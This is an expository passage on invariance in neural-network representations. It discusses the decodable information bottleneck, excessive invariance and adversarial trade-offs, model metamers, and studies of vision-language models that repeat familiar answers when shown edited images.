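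Pendharkar's own experiment separates relevance from predictability. Each 12 × 12 pixel image has a corner patch that shows a random bit, which determines which of two actions earns a reward. For either action, the reward differs by 1 between the two values of the bit. The next bit is random either way, so the bisimulation distance between the two values is 1.

The metric has to compare states action by action. An agent that acts at random earns an average reward of 1/2 for both values, and one that always acts correctly earns 1 for both, so a metric based on the agent's average reward would merge two states that require different actions.

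A linear probe recovered the bit that affected the reward from JEPA's representation only 51% of the time, about chance. When Pendharkar added reward labels to the training, this rose to 100%, while bits that had no effect on the reward stayed near chance. Training by reconstruction kept both the relevant and irrelevant bits. With reward labels on only 2% of the steps, accuracy was 77%. Training with reward labels gave the cleanest selection by relevance in these experiments, but the environments were tiny and the main test of what remained was a linear probe.

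### What a given reader can recover

A probe at chance shows only that this kind of probe can't find the nuisance. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, build this limit into the definition of information. Let V be a class of possible readers, such as all linear classifiers. The information that V can decode about y from z is

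I_V(z→y) = H(y) − the lowest average of −log f(y|z) for any reader f in V.

If V contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller class, it can be much lower. Suppose z contains two independent fair bits, a and b, and the nuisance is a XOR b. A linear classifier can't decode any of the nuisance from z, but a small nonlinear network can decode it completely.

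Dubois and colleagues call a representation V-sufficient if some reader in V can predict the label from it as well as any representation would allow. It is also V-minimal if it makes examples with the same label as hard as possible for readers in V to tell apart. To measure this, Dubois and colleagues divide the photographs of mugs into arbitrary groups in every possible way and test how well readers in V can predict the groups. If no reader can do better than chance, readers in V cannot use the differences between mug photographs, whether they come from lighting, background or something nobody has named.

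If the input determines the label and the representation has both properties, then every reader in V that fits the training data as well as possible provably also achieves the best possible performance on new data. Across 562 networks, V-minimality in the hidden layers correlated strongly with performance on new data.

For shielding, V should contain at least the functions that the later layers can compute. If ten nonlinear layers follow, a linear probe that scores at chance is therefore not enough to show shielding. If someone may retrain those layers, V has to include every function the layers could compute with any weights, not just their current ones.

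The definition is also useful for networks that never discard information completely. A language model's activations may determine the whole prompt, yet a limited class of readers may be able to decode almost nothing about the prompt's wording. That guarantee can fail if the class is expanded to include stronger readers, even if the representation stays the same.

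## Can a representation be invariant to too much?

A classifier should keep the label "mug" when someone dims the lamp, but not when someone replaces the mug with a dog. Keeping the label in the second case is called excessive invariance. It is the opposite of oversensitivity, in which a harmless change alters the label. The representation may fail to change when the object does, or it may change while the later layers still produce the same label.

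Good accuracy doesn't rule out excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show this with a simple task in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions, and the classifier must label it "inner" if it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or "outer" if it lies on a sphere of radius 10. Suppose the classifier computes the point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates, and labels the point "outer" if the result is above 5.5. For a typical outer point, the result is about 9.95 instead of 10, so the classifier reaches perfect accuracy on test data. But raising the last coordinate of the inner point (1, 0, …, 0) to 9.95 moves it to the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner".

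### Same scores, different picture

Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the same error in trained image classifiers. They built a network F that is similar to i-RevNet but invertible all the way to the class scores. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image. Some of them, z_s, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. The network's error rate on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of the standard network ResNet-18.

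Because the network is invertible, they could combine two photographs, A and B:

1. Run the network on A and keep its class scores, z_s.
2. Run it on B and keep everything else, z_n.
3. Put the two parts together and run the network backwards to get a new image, x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image gets exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes, but it looks like B. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any image content with any set of class scores. The problem also occurs in networks that aren't invertible. The researchers adjusted images until an ordinary ResNet gave them nearly the same scores as a different image, and the content again didn't match the scores.

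They trace the error to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. The information the image holds about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

Training increases the first term. Once the class scores predict the label on the training images, the second term is zero, even if z_n could also predict the label by itself. The loss therefore doesn't require the scores to depend on all the evidence in the image. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a separate classifier given only z_n, which the network ignored when classifying, made errors on 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for the class scores.

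The remedy adds an adversary that is trained to predict the label from z_n, while the network is trained to make it fail. (Adversaries used to remove a nuisance instead detect the nuisance in the part the classifier reads.) Another term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. After training, swapping z_n changed a digit's style but no longer its identity. The class scores were as accurate as before, and the error rate of a classifier that received only z_n rose to 27.7%.

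Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information from z_n. But a classifier can still identify the digit from z_n 72% of the time, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time. If the ten digits are equally common, z_n must contain at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. Their theorem on the benefits of this loss assumes that z_n contains no label information.

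### Too much resistance to small changes

One defence against adversarial examples is to train a network to give the same label to every image within some distance ε of a training image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no value of ε works for every change. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by a distance of 19, and so does adding noise too faint to notice. The network may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch if ε is below 19, but it must label the pineapple a goldfinch if ε is above 19.

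A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the classification task. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this trade-off on MNIST with a program that changes one digit into another while altering the image as little as possible. It finds the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and copies some of the differences into the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the program's edits and 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

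When the program succeeded in changing the label people gave an image, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed only 8% to 27% of the time. When the program could change only a small number of pixels, the ordinary network agreed 80% of the time and the others 27% to 58%. Not all five were designed to resist these kinds of change. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist larger and larger changes of one kind, the more resistant networks agreed with people less often.

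One of the tested networks has a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when the change makes people see a different digit.

Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images because these images are so uniform. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and this number can stay the same even when each pixel changes by a fairly large amount. Tramèr and colleagues found that also training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to people's labels, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

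### Model metamers

These experiments look for particular errors, such as a 3 that has become a 5. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test that doesn't require anyone to choose the change in advance:

1. Run the network on a natural image or sound and record its activations at one stage.
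2. Start again from white noise.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the noise by gradient descent until its activations at that stage nearly match the recorded ones.

The result is a model metamer. (In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.) The metamer must match the original in whatever affects the chosen stage, but everything else can stay as random as the starting noise. For instance, if the outlines of objects don't affect the stage, the metamer may have no recognisable outlines, which can reveal this invariance even if nobody thought to test for it. In networks with skip connections, Feather and colleagues used only stages where all the branches meet. Such a stage is a cut, so every later stage matches too, and the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.

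People then tried to sort the metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early stages, which mostly resembled the original images, but little better than chance with metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from two speech networks gave a similar result when people had to identify one of 793 words.

Networks trained by contrastive learning and related methods did no better at late stages. These methods train a network to ignore specific changes to its input, such as cropping, but evidently don't stop it from ignoring others.

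Training against adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, although people still found late-stage metamers harder to recognise than natural images. The metamer test and Tramèr and colleagues' test measure different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. Tramèr and colleagues allow only small changes and look at the final label, while a metamer can differ from the original by any amount but must match all the activations at a stage. A network can therefore improve on one test and get worse on the other.

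Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers either, and the metamers they recognised best were also the easiest for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, reporting that images that match the activations of several networks at once are easier to recognise.

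*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for invariances without gradients. It looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at a chosen layer but produce nearly the same response in one later unit.

A metamer's activations match the original's only approximately, so the test can't prove that a network has erased the difference between them. A network trained on photographs also never had to learn what to do with noise. And a network that copied its input would pass the test, since its metamers would look like the originals.

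### Familiar answers in current models

Vision-language models often give a familiar answer even when the image contradicts it. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026) tested 15 models on classic visual illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the shapes around them, and on altered versions in which the right answer was reversed. They asked two opposite questions about each image ("same?" and "different?") and counted a model as correct only if it got both right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. Guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-5 was systematically wrong on the altered images.

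When Sun and colleagues removed the shapes that create the illusion, GPT-5's score still fell from 96.6% to 52.2% after the same alteration. The model's errors therefore come partly from difficulty detecting the change. The Qwen models' scores fell no more with the illusion than without it, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weak visual processing rather than memory.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. The models they tested counted correctly an average of 17% of the time. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of images from that study to find out whether the errors came from the representation or the readout. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered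 correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones.

In about half the cases where this model gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count more than 50% probability, so the information was available there but didn't determine the answer. Zhou and colleagues then ran the model on the normal image and replaced the activations at the last position with those from the edited image. This had little effect until late in the network, with the largest jump at the attention step of layer 27 out of 36.

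The earlier swaps may have missed visual information still at the image's own positions, so they don't show that the later layers ignore all of it.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, also attributes the problem to the readout. Zhang blurred the part of an image that a question was about and selected 83 cases where this barely changed one model's output. In six models, probes on the image encoder could tell the blurred images from the clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the most likely answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The encoders therefore retain information about the blur. But Zhang selected the cases because the output barely changed, and detecting blur is different from identifying the answer. An unchanged answer may also be correct if the object is still recognisable.

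In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measure the error more directly. They ask each model a question without the image, keep only the questions it answers wrongly, and then ask again with the image. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114, and the question is what he wrote. GPT-5.5 kept its original answer in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 30% of cases overall, so nearly nine in ten of its errors repeated the answer it gave without the image.

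Ma and colleagues' overall results suggest that the problem improves with scale, although they say it does not. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the error rate falls from 63% for the smallest model to 37% for the largest. Every other family they tested shows a similar decline, apart from a negligible rise between the two largest InternVL3 models. Larger models still make the error often.

Language models make a similar error with text. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models programming problems in which they had reversed a key word, for example from "max" to "min". They counted a program as adapting to the change if it failed the original problem's tests, and only 54% did. Fewer may have solved the new problem, because an incorrect program can also fail the original tests.

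### Details that the next question may need

No one can predict which details a general-purpose model will need. Suppose each question about a photograph concerns one of 1,000 yes-or-no details, each equally likely to be asked about. For any one question, the other 999 details are irrelevant. But a model whose representation keeps only 100 details can answer 10% of the questions and must guess the rest. Its accuracy would be 55%, compared with 50% from guessing every answer. A representation can therefore discard too much even if each detail it discards is irrelevant to almost every question.

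If the question comes before the photograph, a model could in principle discard any details irrelevant to that question. But the user's next question may depend on those details.

Erasing a detail also prevents any later stage from recovering it, as Feather and colleagues point out. If the detail is still present but later layers don't use it, retraining those layers may be enough to make use of it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model on edited images, then moved the fine-tuned decoder layers into the original model. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2% as they replaced more layers, so the original image encoder must have been passing on much of the information that the original decoder failed to use.

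For a general-purpose model, ignoring a detail in later computation is therefore usually safer than erasing it from the representation. However, the retained detail takes up space and can interfere with other features.

### When a retained detail misleads

A detail that remains available can also become a shortcut. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a cue to every MNIST training image that gave away the digit. In one version, the cue was a single pixel whose position depended on the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. In the other, the cue was a background texture, and the test images had a random texture. All the networks made almost no errors on the training images. The table shows their error rates on the test images.

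| Cue in training | Ordinary ResNet | Invertible network | Invertible network with label adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The networks had learned to rely on the cue and largely ignored the digit's shape. If an earlier layer had erased the pixel or the texture, the later layers would have had to use the digit. Adding the adversary to the network reduced errors by 22 and 14 percentage points, but many remained.

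Current models also rely on such cues. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, counting accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the background prompts the familiar answer. Similarly, the share of programs that adapted to a reversed word rose from 54% to 66% when Ismailov and Asanova replaced a descriptive function name with a neutral one. The original name may also have made the prompt ambiguous, since it still described the old task.

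In these cases, someone already knew which cue was misleading. Removing the background would be a mistake if the next question were about where the ostrich is standing.

An information bottleneck alone can't determine whether a representation keeps the pixel or the digit's shape, because both always indicate the same label in Jacobsen and colleagues' training images. If training happens to preserve the pixel, it may permanently remove information about the shape.
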